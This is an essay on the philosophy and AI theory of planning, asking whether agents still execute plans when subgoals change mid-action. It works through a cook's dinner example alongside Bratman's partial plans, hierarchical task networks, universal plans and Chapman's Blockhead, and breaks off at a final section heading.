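# Can agents be modelled as executing plans when their subgoals change mid-action?

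## Why mid-action changes of subgoal are a problem for plan models

In philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence, plan models describe agents as acting by carrying out plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the broadest sense, as any being with the capacity to act. People are the usual examples, but researchers in artificial intelligence also use the word for robots and programs. A plan model explains why a woman is at the greengrocer's at four in the afternoon by what she plans to serve for dinner at eight. But people often drop, replace or add subgoals, or intermediate aims, while they are acting, and it is then unclear whether they are still carrying out a plan or doing something that only began with one.

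The problem arises with actions that take time. Donald Davidson, whose essays shaped the modern philosophy of action, mostly discussed actions like flicking a switch, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out. Flicking a switch is over before anyone could change her mind about it, but someone cooking dinner has plenty of time to do so. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, traces the problem to the fact that nobody can act directly at a distance in time, so a long undertaking has to consist of small steps, each taken at its own moment. The agent can reconsider at each step, and by the later ones she usually knows things she did not know when she made the plan.

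### Plans, goals and subgoals

A goal is a state of affairs an agent is trying to bring about, and a plan is a representation of what to do to reach it. *Cognitive Processes in Planning* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1978) treats planning as the first of two stages. The agent decides on a course of action before acting, then monitors and guides its execution. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) describes the version most AI researchers used at the time, in which the agent looks for a path from a starting state to a goal state. Each action on the path has preconditions (what must be true before it can happen), effects (what is true afterwards) and a decomposition (the smaller actions that make it up).

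Decomposition is what gives a plan its hierarchy. Take a cook who has invited guests for eight o'clock and has decided on mushroom risotto. Her plan, written out, might look like this:

- Give the guests dinner at eight
  - Make a mushroom risotto
    - Buy mushrooms and rice
    - Make stock
    - Cook the rice in the stock and add the mushrooms
  - Lay the table

A subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues for the sake of another goal. A cook wants stock because she wants to make risotto, and she wants to make risotto because she wants to feed her guests. Subgoals are hard to place in one common division of practical reasoning. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) separate deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to achieve, from means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to achieve it and produces plans. The risotto falls under both, because it is a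 means of feeding her guests and also her goal when she goes shopping. If she gives it up, she changes both how she will feed her guests and what she is shopping for.

A printed recipe also fits the definition of a plan, even though nobody is executing it while the book stays on the shelf. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) reserve the word "plan" for those that an agent has adopted. They call the others plans-as-recipes, which amount to beliefs about which actions would produce which effects. The plan that matters for the cook is the one she has adopted, wherever she got it from.

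Executing a plan means doing what it prescribes because it prescribes it, so reaching the plan's goal is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Davidson's in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man got the result he had planned for, but not by executing his plan, because the death came about in a way that had nothing to do with what he had worked out. So the cook's guests eating well at eight does not show that she executed the plan she had at four.

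### Four changes to one dinner

Suppose now that the cook has set to work, and that one of four things happens.

| Case | What happens | What she does | Level of the plan | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The shop has no mushrooms | Buys peas | Bottom: a means to the risotto | Obstacle |
| (b) | A guest turns out not to eat rice | Changes the dish | Middle: the risotto and everything under it | Obstacle |
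| (c) | She notices that the stock would make a good soup | Adds a course | Middle: a new subgoal beside the risotto | Opportunity |
| (d) | The guests cancel | Gives up the dinner | Top: the goal itself | Obstacle |

The contrast between obstacles and opportunities follows Bratman and colleagues, who want an agent to be sensitive to both "problems and opportunities". A rough test is to ask what would have happened if the cook had taken no notice. In (c), dinner would have gone ahead without soup. In the other three cases, continuing with the old plan would have got her stuck, left someone hungry, or fed nobody. The distinction is not sharp, and Bratman and colleagues count a chance to avoid an unexpected threat as a kind of opportunity.

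The obstacles also differ in kind. When the shop has no mushrooms, one step becomes impossible. In (b) she can still make risotto, but it would no longer feed everyone at the table. In (d) she could still do almost everything on the list, including laying the table, but there would be no point in doing it.

If an agent abandons something that was a means to a further end, then according to Bratman and colleagues the larger plan now has a gap, and the threat of incoherence will normally prompt the agent to reason about how to fill it. The cook who finds the mushroom crate empty is in this position. If the abandoned plan was not a means to anything else the agent intends, it leaves no gap, but there may still be a desire behind it that can lead to new deliberation if an occasion comes up. The cook whose guests cancel has no plan to repair tonight, but she may invite them again for next week.

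The level of a change depends partly on how we describe the plan. Using peas is a low-level substitution if she was making a risotto, but if she was making a *mushroom* risotto, it also changes the dish, and (a) moves up a level towards (b). The right description depends on what she had decided rather than on anything in the kitchen, and she may not have decided it very exactly.

### Reopening a decision and changing the plan

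In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani insists on separating two questions that arise once an agent can depart from a plan. The first is when the agent should reconsider, which means suspending an earlier decision and deliberating again. The second is how the agent should revise its plan if it then chooses differently, including changing whatever else is needed to keep the plan coherent.

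Cariani gives the example of a traveller who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. One of her favourite artists then announces a show in the Washington area, where she would otherwise be. This new option may lead her to reconsider her plan, as could a new belief (the musical has been postponed) or a changed desire (she has gone off musicals). She can weigh the concert against the musical and still go to New York, in which case she has reconsidered her plan without revising it. If she picks the concert, the hotel booking no longer makes sense and she will want to do something about the tickets.

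The cook can be wrong about when to reconsider her plan but right about how to revise it, or the reverse. If she reconsiders the menu every ten minutes, dinner won't be ready at eight, however sensible each new menu is. If she drops the risotto as soon as she hears about the guest but still buys the rice because it was on the list, she has reconsidered the right decision at the right time but revised the plan badly.

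Two kinds of change can look like revision even when the agent has reconsidered nothing. The first is filling in a detail that the plan left open. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who decides to buy a book but leaves for later whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. When she chooses a card at the till, she isn't reopening a decision, because she hadn't yet made one about which card to use. The second is adding to the plan, as with the soup in case (c). If the cook had decided on a single course, she must reopen that decision to add another. If she hadn't thought of soup, she has no earlier decision to reopen, and she adds to her plan in much the same way as she first made it. The description of the case doesn't specify which of these is true.

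### The argument from revision

The worry about plan models can now be put as a short argument. It is a reconstruction, and belongs to no one author.

1. An agent executes a plan only if it does what the plan prescribes, having fixed the plan beforehand.
2. Agents routinely change their subgoals after they have begun to act.
3. So agents who do this are not executing plans.

The demand for a plan fixed beforehand comes naturally to people who have built early AI planning systems. Until shortly before 1988, according to Bratman and colleagues, these systems typically constructed plans before execution and separately from it, and their designers assumed that the relevant conditions would not change in the meantime. Many practical systems did monitor execution and replan when something went wrong, but their replanning components also assumed that the world would not change while they ran. Suchman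 writes that, taken strictly, modelling action as the enactment of a plan means claiming that the plan matches the structure of the action part for part, as a good model of DNA matches the structure of the molecule. Her chapter on plans opens with a quoted description of the European navigator, who can carry out his operating plan almost mechanically once he has made it.

Fewer people seem to have believed this of everyday life. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, say that people make only sketchy plans for an ordinary day and usually need nothing more. Someone brushing her teeth decides to answer her letters after lunch without listing the correspondents or drafting the replies, and works out each step when she gets to it. Designers of planning systems also allowed for plans to change. The system in *A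 Structure For Plans and Behavior*, a report from the research institute SRI, guides a user through a task and can continue planning from any point during execution if an unexpected event upsets the plan. So the argument applies to a stricter view of plans than some of their best-known proponents held.

The objection still has some force. A defender of plan models who no longer requires plans to be fixed beforehand has to say what a plan is instead. If a plan is whatever the agent is going by at the moment, then everyone who acts on purpose is executing a plan, and calling the cook's behaviour plan execution adds nothing to calling it purposeful. Suchman similarly complains that describing purposeful action as being in accord with plans and goals only repeats that it is purposeful. The defender needs a notion of plan loose enough to cover what the cook did with the peas, but tight enough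 that some purposeful behaviour could fall outside it.

Few people would dispute that subgoals routinely change during action, but there is less evidence for this than one might expect. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth state that conditions, available actions and even goals may change during the execution of a plan. In their example, population growth and inflation made American Social Security legislation less effective than its planners had expected, but the goal of economic security stayed the same. Their own data come from planning, before any action. They asked people to think aloud while planning a day of errands around an imaginary town, and one participant proposed heading southeast and took it back almost at once. Such revisions are part of planning, whereas the argument needs subgoals that change after action has begun. The evidence for those so far is cases like the cook's. Perhaps that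 is enough, since the argument would work with only one such case.

The word "beforehand" is a weaker point in the argument. It could mean before the whole action, or only before the steps that the plan covers. When the cook decides on peas, she has an amended plan before she pays for them. On the narrower reading, she executes the mushroom plan until she reaches the empty crate and the pea plan from then on, so she always has a plan to execute. The argument would then show only that she has not executed any *one* plan from four o'clock to eight. Whether that is true depends on whether the pea plan is a new plan or the old one with a repair.

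There are five main responses to the argument. Some people hold that acting is executing a plan, and that the plan itself contains tests, alternatives or provisions for further planning, so the cook is still following it when she buys peas. Michael Bratman, the philosopher who co-wrote the 1988 paper, treats a plan more loosely, as a commitment that settles some things, leaves others for later and can be reconsidered, though not too readily. Others leave execution much as it was but add a level above the plan, where the agent reasons about whether it is worth thinking again. Suchman accepts the conclusion, because she thinks people work out what to do from their circumstances and use a plan roughly as a traveller uses a map. A fifth view, which draws on work such as Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of extended action, also accepts it. On this view, the cook has only a loose idea at four o'clock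 of what would count as a good dinner, and she decides that, too, as she cooks.

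## The view that acting is executing a plan

Miller, Galanter and Pribram took up plans because they thought the psychology of their day did not explain how knowledge leads to action. Edward Tolman had argued that a rat learns a maze by building a mental map of it. His critic Edwin Guthrie replied that a map would leave the rat "buried in thought", because knowing where the food is does not explain going to get it. *Images and Plans* sides with Tolman about the map but concedes Guthrie's point. Miller, Galanter and Pribram proposed that behaviour gets its structure from a plan with the same structure, which the organism is executing. If they are right, the cook is executing a plan when she buys peas, and the question is whether it can be the plan she had at four o'clock.

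### Loops inside loops

Miller and his co-authors treat a feedback loop called the TOTE (test-operate-test-exit) as the basic unit of a plan. Numan (2015), in *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior*, explains that the test compares the actual outcome of behaviour with the expected one. The organism keeps acting and testing until the two match, then stops.

Their standard example is hammering a nail, which *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* summarises. The carpenter checks whether the nail is flush with the surface. If it sticks up, she checks whether the hammer is raised, raises it if necessary, and strikes. Then she checks the nail again. Checking and raising the hammer form a small loop inside the "operate" part of the larger one, and hammering this nail may itself be one operation in building a shelf. The cook's evening has similar loops. She adds stock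 to the rice until it is soft as part of making a risotto, which is part of giving a dinner.

The carpenter's plan does not specify the number of blows, so she executes the same plan whether she needs four or nine. An agent can therefore have a plan before she acts without having settled her movements, which weakens the argument from revision.

But if the nail bends, it never becomes flush, and a carpenter following the loop goes on hitting it. *Hierarchical inclusion*, a short text on nesting one plan inside another as a single action, points out that the inner plan must be certain to end, or the outer plan may never reach its next action. A cook with only a loop for buying mushrooms would keep checking the empty crate and never get to the next step of the recipe.

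Mismatches have a different role in Numan's own theory of the brain. He proposes that the hippocampus compares expected with actual outcomes and, when they differ, sends an error signal to the prefrontal cortex, which forms a new plan. He cites many studies in which animals with damage to this system keep making a response that no longer works, mostly when they have no obvious external cue to guide them. Such an error signal would get the cook away from the crate, but only by giving her a new plan. To answer the argument from revision, the defender needs a plan that already contains more than one way of doing things.

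### Plans as what people intend

The philosophers Alvin Goldman, Myles Brand and Alfred Mele reached a similar view by asking what a person intends when she intends to do something. They all answer, in different ways, that she intends a plan. For Goldman, an action plan consists of a want together with beliefs about which acts would lead to what the agent wants, and an act is intentional only if such a plan causes it in the right way. Mele treats intending as being settled on executing a plan, but for someone who intends to raise her hand, that plan may be only a representation of raising it. This lets the view cover everything people do on purpose without planning it beforehand. It also easily accounts for the cook buying peas, since she has a plan to buy them as soon as she intends to, though not necessarily the plan she had at four o'clock.

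Pollock states the view most directly in *Planning Agents*, where he writes that agents select actions by planning and that performing them "is a matter of plan execution". He thinks that human plans are schematic. His plan for a cup of coffee has three steps: walk to the kitchen door, walk from there to the espresso machine, and make an espresso. He works out where to put his feet as he goes, from his sense of balance and whatever is in the way. Whether he grinds the beans or fills the boiler first may depend on where he is standing, or on a whim. So he doesn't mean that agents run through a plan like a computer program, which Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, call the plan-as-program view and contrast with their own.

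He regards this as good policy. New information keeps bringing new opportunities and goals, and a plan that makes few unnecessary commitments is less likely to conflict with them. For example, people plan to do something "this afternoon" but rarely at 3:07:13 PM. They compare plans by weighing the value of the goal and the chance of reaching it against the expected disadvantages, rather than looking for a plan that is guaranteed to work.

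On Pollock's account, an agent who grinds the beans first is executing the plan even if it doesn't specify the order, because grinding them first is a way of doing what the plan prescribes. The account therefore covers details the agent hadn't settled. But Pollock says that execution also involves the "refinement, revision, or abortion" of the plan, and his account explains some of these more easily than others. If the espresso machine is broken and the agent makes tea, he is no longer doing what "prepare a cup of espresso" prescribes. He may be following a fallback that came with the plan, or he may have made a new plan on the spot.

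### A plan with spare methods

AI researchers have a formalism, the hierarchical task network, in which the plan can include the fallback. A hierarchical task network is a set of tasks with constraints on how to carry them out. In *HTN Acting*, de Silva (2018) writes it as a pair [S, φ], where S is the set of tasks and φ the constraints. Some tasks are actions, which the agent can perform directly if their preconditions hold. For any other task, the agent needs a method, a stored recipe that replaces the task with smaller ones. A constraint may put one task before another, written n ≺ n′, or require something to be true before a task, after it, or throughout the time between two tasks.

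The cook's knowledge might look like this in part:

| Task | Method | Condition | Smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give dinner | Cook at home | The guests are coming | Make a main dish; lay the table; serve |
| Make a main dish | Risotto | Every guest eats rice | Buy rice; get a vegetable; make stock; cook the rice |
| Make a main dish | Gnocchi | There are potatoes in the house | Boil potatoes; make the dough; cook the gnocchi |
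| Get a vegetable | Mushrooms | The shop has mushrooms | Pick out mushrooms; pay |
| Get a vegetable | Peas | The shop has peas | Pick out peas; pay |

At four o'clock she has one task, to give dinner. The only method for it replaces it with three tasks: making the main dish, setting the table and serving. The first two have to come before serving. Nothing has to come before the main dish, so she can start there. She chooses risotto, which replaces the main dish with four smaller tasks, and the last of these now has to come before serving. She chooses mushrooms for the vegetable, and now has actions she can perform without breaking them down further.

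In de Silva's formalism, each time the agent breaks down a task, it records the tasks it is now pursuing and the methods it could have used instead. These unused methods matter when a subgoal changes. When the cook finds the crate empty, she still has peas on record as a way of getting a vegetable. She switches to peas and leaves the stock, the rice and the table as they were. When she hears that a guest doesn't eat rice, switching to peas doesn't help, but gnocchi are on record one level up, as an alternative to risotto. She drops the remaining risotto tasks and still lays the table.

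De Silva's example is a Mars rover that has to pass soil data to a lander. If its battery is low, it sends the data by radio. Otherwise it drives to the lander, uploads the data and delivers the soil sample. Suppose the rover has chosen to drive but first processes some photographs. Each job takes half a full charge, and the rover may not start driving on half a charge or less. Both of its methods for navigating now fail, so it sends the data by radio. The lander gets the data but not the sample, which the rover may later throw away to make room. The rover has therefore dropped the subgoal of delivering the sample partway through a task that it still completes, using only methods that were in its library from the start.

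A planner that looked ahead might have avoided this. Traditional planners for task networks compare the consequences of different methods before they suggest any action, so they can guarantee that a plan will reach its goal as long as no action fails and nothing outside interferes. De Silva's agent commits to a method and begins to act on it before it has broken down all the other tasks. This lets it respond quickly to changes, but it can also choose a method that cannot achieve the goal.

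The library handles the other two changes to the dinner less well. When the cook thinks of making soup, no method has failed, so the agent doesn't look for an alternative. De Silva's algorithm also processes outside events, but it would treat soup as a new task. When the guests cancel, the only method for giving dinner no longer applies. A task with no methods left counts as failed, even though the cook has only lost her reason to give a dinner.

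### The conditional plan

A defender can cover all four cases by saying that the cook's real plan was conditional. LaValle (2020) points out in *A plan* that a plan may be more than a sequence of actions. If an agent can't predict what will happen, its plan can specify an action for each possible state of the world or, if it can't observe the state, for each body of information it might have by then. The cook's plan at four o'clock would then have been to buy mushrooms if there were any and peas otherwise, to change the dish if a guest couldn't eat it, to add soup if the stock turned out well, and to stop if nobody was coming.

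This is the strongest reply to the argument from revision, because someone who makes it can accept that a plan must be settled beforehand and still deny the conclusion. Let h be the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. In decision theory, a policy is a rule π that assigns an action π(h) to every history the agent may meet. If the cook has such a policy at four o'clock and acts on it until eight, her subgoals change as she finds out which branch of the policy she is on, but her plan stays the same.

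#### Too many branches

Suppose the evening has twelve steps, and at each step the cook may observe that all is well, that there is an obstacle, or that there is an opportunity. There are then 3¹² = 531,441 possible complete histories. Because she acts after every observation, a full policy also needs an entry for each partial history, which brings the total to 3 + 3² + … + 3¹² = 797,160 entries. At one entry a second without a break, she would need more than nine days to work out a policy for one evening. With four more steps, the number of complete histories rises to about 43 million.

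Even this assumes that someone can list the possible observations. Pollock's plan for feeding his cat is to open a can, put the food in a bowl and set it in front of the cat. The plan won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose or frightened by the dishwasher, and he notes that one could keep adding such qualifications indefinitely.

AI researchers argued about a similar problem in the late 1980s. Marcel Schoppers had proposed "universal plans", which *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines as functions from states to operators, or actions. An agent with a universal plan looks at the current state after each step and takes the action the plan assigns to that state. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that a table of these assignments must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. He concluded that an agent in an uncertain world has to do some of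 its thinking while it acts.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would also rule out vision. The argument shows that an *arbitrary* function of many inputs needs an enormous circuit, and an arbitrary function of all the pixels in an image would need one too. Vision is possible because images have a great deal of structure, and Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have structure as well. The cook would need all 797,160 entries only if each history required a different response. If the right action depended only on which step she had reached and what she saw there, 36 entries would be enough.

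Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are 45! possible arrangements, or about 10⁵⁶, and Blockhead acts correctly in every one using a control circuit of 152 gates and a simulated visual system. It keeps a few movable markers on the scene, including one on the block to be copied and one on another block with the same letter. If anything is on top of the matching block, Blockhead moves it to the table without identifying it. Then it adds the matching block to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one. The arrangements differ almost entirely in which blocks lie on top of which, and the program ignores nearly all of these differences.

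Chapman calls Blockhead a trivial system for a trivial problem, and it doesn't show that every domain is as easy. According to *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000), universal plans whose size and running time grow only polynomially can't be guaranteed to find a solution whenever one exists. That limit applies to universal plans in general, and particular domains may be much easier. Cooking dinner is probably one of them, because most of what could happen in a kitchen makes no difference to what the cook should do next. So counting the possibilities refutes the idea that she worked out a long table of branches at four o'clock, but she could still have used a short rule that does the same job.

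#### A plan for everything

Chapman, however, insists that Pengi, a program he had designed with Philip Agre, uses no plans, "universal or approximate", and Blockhead has the same architecture. This makes it awkward to use Blockhead to defend the conditional plan. Blockhead's behaviour does match a policy, since what it does depends on what it has seen and where its markers are. If matching a policy were enough for executing a plan, Blockhead would be executing one and Chapman would be wrong.

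If a plan can include every change of course as a branch, then every agent would be executing one. Whenever an agent's action at each moment is some function of its history, that function is a policy π that the agent's behaviour matches. If chance plays a part, π can assign probabilities to actions. This argument assumes nothing else about the agent, so it applies equally to the cook, a thermostat, and someone who changes course at every distraction. A defender who says that the cook was following a plan with every change in it as a branch has therefore not yet ruled out anything she might have done.

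A record of the evening wouldn't help him much either. It shows what she did after only twelve of the 797,160 histories, so it fits every policy that gives the same actions after those twelve, including some that would have had her walk out if the shop had run out of rice.

The "because" in the definition of execution is missing here. The plan has to be a state of the cook's that represents what to do and causes what she does. Goldman's account already required such a cause. The rover meets the requirement fairly clearly. Its radio method is a stored item that lists steps, and if an engineer deleted it, the rover would no longer fall back on the radio. Blockhead is a less clear case. Its circuit is a cause, since changing a gate would change its behaviour, but it is hard to find a part of the circuit that represents a course of action. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is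 enough for a plan, but the disagreement is now about how the program works inside.

Even behaviour that looks highly organised might not settle whether an agent is executing a plan. *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (Suppes, 1969) argues that simple conditioning can produce the same structure as a hierarchy of TOTE loops. Suppes treats such a hierarchy as a finite automaton, a device with a limited number of internal states whose next state depends on its present state and the input. He then proves that for any connected automaton, some stimulus-response model comes to match it in the long run.

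The last response can serve as the internal state. Suppes imagines a rat in a maze with a card at every junction. A black card means it should turn the same way as last time, and a white card means it should turn the other way. The rat only has to learn which way to turn for each of the four combinations of previous turn and card. Suppes wasn't sure a rat could do this, but his colleagues had trained two pigeons to respond like two-state automata, with error rates well under one per cent.

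Michael Arbib objected that the result held only for fairly simple TOTE hierarchies. Suppes replied in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* that Arbib's arguments had not persuaded him. Even on Suppes's reading, the theorem doesn't abolish plans. He compares it to the reduction of mathematics to set theory, which didn't abolish differential equations. But the theorem counts against inferring a plan from the structure of behaviour, since a pigeon with well-drilled habits could show the same structure.

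### Compact rules and plan libraries

Defenders of the view do best to give up the giant table and keep the library of methods. Suppose that each of the cook's twelve steps is a task with three methods, one for each thing she might observe at that step. She needs to store only 36 methods, which together generate 3¹² courses of action, the same 531,441 that seemed too many. The methods also represent what to do and cause her to do it, so the charge of triviality doesn't apply. The saving depends on the steps being fairly independent. If the choice of vegetable restricts the choice of dish, which restricts the choice of wine, she needs more methods or more conditions on them. A general rule such as "get something green that goes with rice" can reduce the number again.

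This makes the view a claim about people that could be false. If it is true, the cook had something about peas, or about vegetables in general, in mind before she reached the crate, and this led her to buy the peas.

But Bratman and colleagues' distinction between the recipes an agent knows and the plans she has adopted causes trouble here, because the cook can know how to use peas without planning to buy them. She presumably knows forty dishes, and it would be odd to say that she had planned all forty for tonight, each on condition that the others fell through. She may buy the same peas in the same way whether or not she planned for them. If at four o'clock she thought "mushrooms, or peas if they're out", her plan already contained the change. If she only knew that peas go in risotto, she didn't form the plan to buy them until she was at the crate.

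A library also can't contain a substitute that she has never thought of. The defender can add a last branch for such cases: if nothing here works, think of something else. People probably do have a standing policy like that, and it fits both Ginsberg's demand for some thinking at the time and Pollock's claim that planning goes on during execution. The branch would cover any change, but it prescribes only thinking. If the cook stops at the crate and thinks of broad beans, the policy explains why she stopped to think, but she has only just made the plan to buy them.

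## The view that plans are partial commitments

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people adopt before they have worked out how to carry them out. Anyone with such a plan has to fill in the details eventually, as the cook does when she chooses a vegetable in the shop. Bratman can therefore accept that her plan at four o'clock didn't include broad beans and still hold that she is carrying it out when she buys them.

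So Bratman can reject the first premise of the argument from revision, that an agent can execute a plan only if she has already fixed it.

### What a plan settles

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do as each situation arises. He gives two reasons. Thinking takes time, which people often lack at the moment of action, so it helps to have done some of it earlier. People also need to coordinate with each other and with themselves at other times. The cook's guests can arrange to come at eight only if she has settled that there will be a dinner.

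His own example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He intends to take it but hasn't decided how to get from his hotel to the airport, so the intention leaves him with a problem to solve. The afternoon limousine conflicts with his plan to meet an old friend, so he considers taking a cab or a bus after the meeting, weighing speed and convenience against cost. He treats the flight and the meeting as settled, and they determine which options he needs to think about.

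Plans are subject to two norms. The first, consistency, requires that an agent be able to carry out all her plans together in the world as she believes it to be. The limousine fails this test. The second, means-end coherence, requires her to fill in her plans with means at least as far as she believes is necessary *now*. A traveller who has no idea on Friday how he will get to the airport is coherent, but he becomes incoherent if it is time to leave and he still has no idea.

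Consistency also saves the agent work. If the cook knows forty dishes and could make each with any of ten vegetables, she has 400 combinations to choose from. Once she has settled on risotto, only ten are left. Bratman and colleagues built this reduction in work into their design for an artificial agent, in which a main role of plans is to limit further reasoning.

### Changing the means and keeping the end

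Plans are also hierarchical, so an agent can reconsider one level of a plan without reconsidering the level above it. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, imagines a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law. The student has replaced one sub-plan with another but is still carrying out the plan to earn a law degree. If the student sees a conclusive reason to switch, continuing with criminal law would be stubborn.

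In a footnote to the 1992 paper, Bratman adds that someone who intends to hit a target and gets new information about where it is will normally change his subsidiary intentions about how to hit it. He calls such changes "characteristic of having an intention". On this account, a change of subgoal in the middle of an action can be a sign that the agent still has her plan. There would have been more reason to doubt that the cook intended to give a dinner if she had looked at the empty crate and gone home without wondering what else to cook.

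The four changes to the dinner put different demands on the theory:

- **(a) No mushrooms.** If she had settled on mushrooms, she has to reopen that decision, because she can't rationally intend to buy them from a shop that she believes has none. Otherwise she is only filling in a detail. The dinner stays settled either way.
- **(b) A guest who doesn't eat rice.** Partiality doesn't cover this one if she had settled on risotto. Means-end coherence requires her to find some way of feeding the guest, but she could do that by making an omelette. Before she has bought the rice, it may be worth rethinking the whole dish. With the rice already in the pan, the omelette is probably better.
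- **(c) The soup.** Nothing in her plan calls for soup, so she isn't solving a problem that the plan left her with. She can add it as long as it is compatible with what she has settled. If the soup would use up the stock she needs for the risotto, she has to drop the idea or reopen the menu.
- **(d) The guests cancel.** Here neither feature helps, because there is no longer a dinner for the lower parts of the plan to serve. She was executing her plan until the phone rang, and then she stopped.

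The last case isn't a problem for the theory, since nobody needs to show that she is still giving a dinner if the guests aren't coming. But (b) and (d) both raise the question of when an agent should reconsider something she has settled, and we can't answer it by pointing out that plans are partial.

The theory must also exclude some purposeful behaviour. Millgram's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 book of the same title, gives a possible example. He observes that mobile phones have accustomed people to rearranging their plans almost from minute to minute, and says that in Bratman's sense these are "scarcely plans at all". These people claim to be filling in a loose plan, but Millgram remarks that it looks different to someone they fail to meet for lunch.

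The lunch date example raises a fair point, and Bratman's theory can explain why. People tend to adjust their other plans to fit what they have already decided. If someone has booked a table and turned down another invitation because of a lunch, then the lunch was settled, and calling it off is more than filling in a detail. Looking for such adjustments won't decide every case, since the cook may have firmly decided on the mushrooms without arranging anything around them. But it lets the theory exclude a person who pursues one purpose after another and never lets an earlier decision limit a later one.

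### When to leave a settled question alone

The third norm is stability. An agent should normally leave settled questions settled, because plans she keeps reopening do little to save thought or help with coordination. Some new beliefs require her to reconsider, most obviously the belief that she can't do what she intended. Others give her no reason to, such as the belief that what she chose has one more advantage. The difficult cases fall in between. In Bratman's example, someone who has decided to go to the theatre finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them.

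Donald Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. He saw no general reason for an agent to act on an intention if her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out the effort of reconsidering. By the time an agent acts, she has usually settled some of the means and fitted other plans around the intention, so reconsidering it may mean reconsidering those too. Sometimes she would change her mind if she thought again, but the improvement would be too small to be worth the trouble. It can then be reasonable for her to carry out an intention she would reasonably have abandoned if she had reconsidered it.

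An agent usually can't tell whether reconsidering a plan would be worthwhile without doing some of the reconsidering. Bratman says that someone who regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate would get hopelessly tangled up. He thinks people mostly rely on habits, including the habit of noticing some kinds of problem and passing over others.

This leads to his two-tier account. At the upper tier, we judge an agent's habits of reconsideration by how much we can expect them to help her satisfy her rational desires in the long run. At the lower tier, we judge a particular failure to reconsider by whether it came from a reasonable habit. If it was reasonable for her both to form the intention and not to reconsider it, it is reasonable for her to act on it.

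Suppose that on each of ten evenings the cook learns something that might make her rethink the menu. Rethinking takes 6 units of time and trouble. On three evenings it would improve dinner by 20 units, and on the other seven it would change nothing.

| Habit | Times she rethinks | Improvement | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rethink | 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Never rethink | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
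| Rethink when the news seems serious | 3 (two of them useful) | 40 | 18 | 22 |

The third habit is the best of the three, but on one evening it keeps her from rethinking when doing so would have left her 14 units better off. On Bratman's account, she was still reasonable not to rethink.

Bratman argues that agents' habits of reconsidering plans also affect coordination, so stability isn't just a by-product of how they schedule their thinking. If I know that you rarely reconsider a lunch appointment, I'll be more willing to make one with you and to go out of my way to keep it. Someone starting a book will find it easier to justify the early sacrifices if she knows that she won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to give up. Even agents who could think instantly and without effort would still get both benefits from stability.

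The answer seems right about lunches and books, but it gives more reason to keep some parts of a plan fixed than others. The guests need to know whether there will be a dinner at eight, but have little reason to care how firmly the cook is committed to mushrooms. If thinking took her no effort, she might still have good reason to keep the dinner fixed, but much less to keep the choice of vegetable fixed.

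### Rule-worship and the toxin

Two-tier accounts have a well-known difficulty, which J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. A rule utilitarian judges rules by their consequences but judges acts by whether they follow the rules. Suppose the rule about keeping promises has good consequences, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would have better ones. Someone who accepted the rule only for its consequences seems to have no reason to follow it here, and Smart called following it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Similarly, if the cook knows she would do better to rethink the menu tonight, it is hard to see why she should care that her habit of not rethinking usually serves her well.

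Bratman applies the two-tier account only to cases where it isn't obvious to an agent that reconsidering would be worthwhile. If it is obvious, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, she is obliged to reconsider, whatever her habits are. He doesn't build an exception for obvious cases into every good habit, because he thinks a habit without the exception might sometimes have better results.

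Edward McClennen thinks Bratman should go further, for Bratman's own reasons. McClennen discusses a version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you. A machine tests whether you have the intention and are capable of acting on it, and if you pass, the money is in your account by morning. By the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking. But if you can foresee at midnight that you won't drink, you fail the test.

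McClennen's solution is to be a resolute chooser, who forms the intention to drink and then drinks. He argues that the person at midnight and the same person the next afternoon have a coordination problem, and Bratman already counts the benefits of coordinating with oneself in favour of stability. A policy of sticking to such plans would win the million, so it has the kind of justification that Bratman requires of habits.

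Bratman replies that by the afternoon it is obvious that drinking would be silly, so the case falls outside his two-tier account. This reply is consistent, but it depends entirely on Smart's worry. Someone who sees nothing irrational in following a good policy when breaking it would be better has no reason to accept this limit on the account, and can take the money. The dispute matters less for ordinary action because, as Bratman points out, it rarely becomes obvious to someone writing a book or planning to meet a friend that they would do best to give up the plan.

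Bratman also suspects that McClennen's position may be right for designers of artificial agents. A designer can choose whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run and build it in. Smart's criticism of people who accept a rule for its results and then ignore the results doesn't apply to the designer herself. If Bratman is right, it could make sense to build a robot that sticks to its plan when a reflective person should abandon hers.

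### Plans dropped without a second thought

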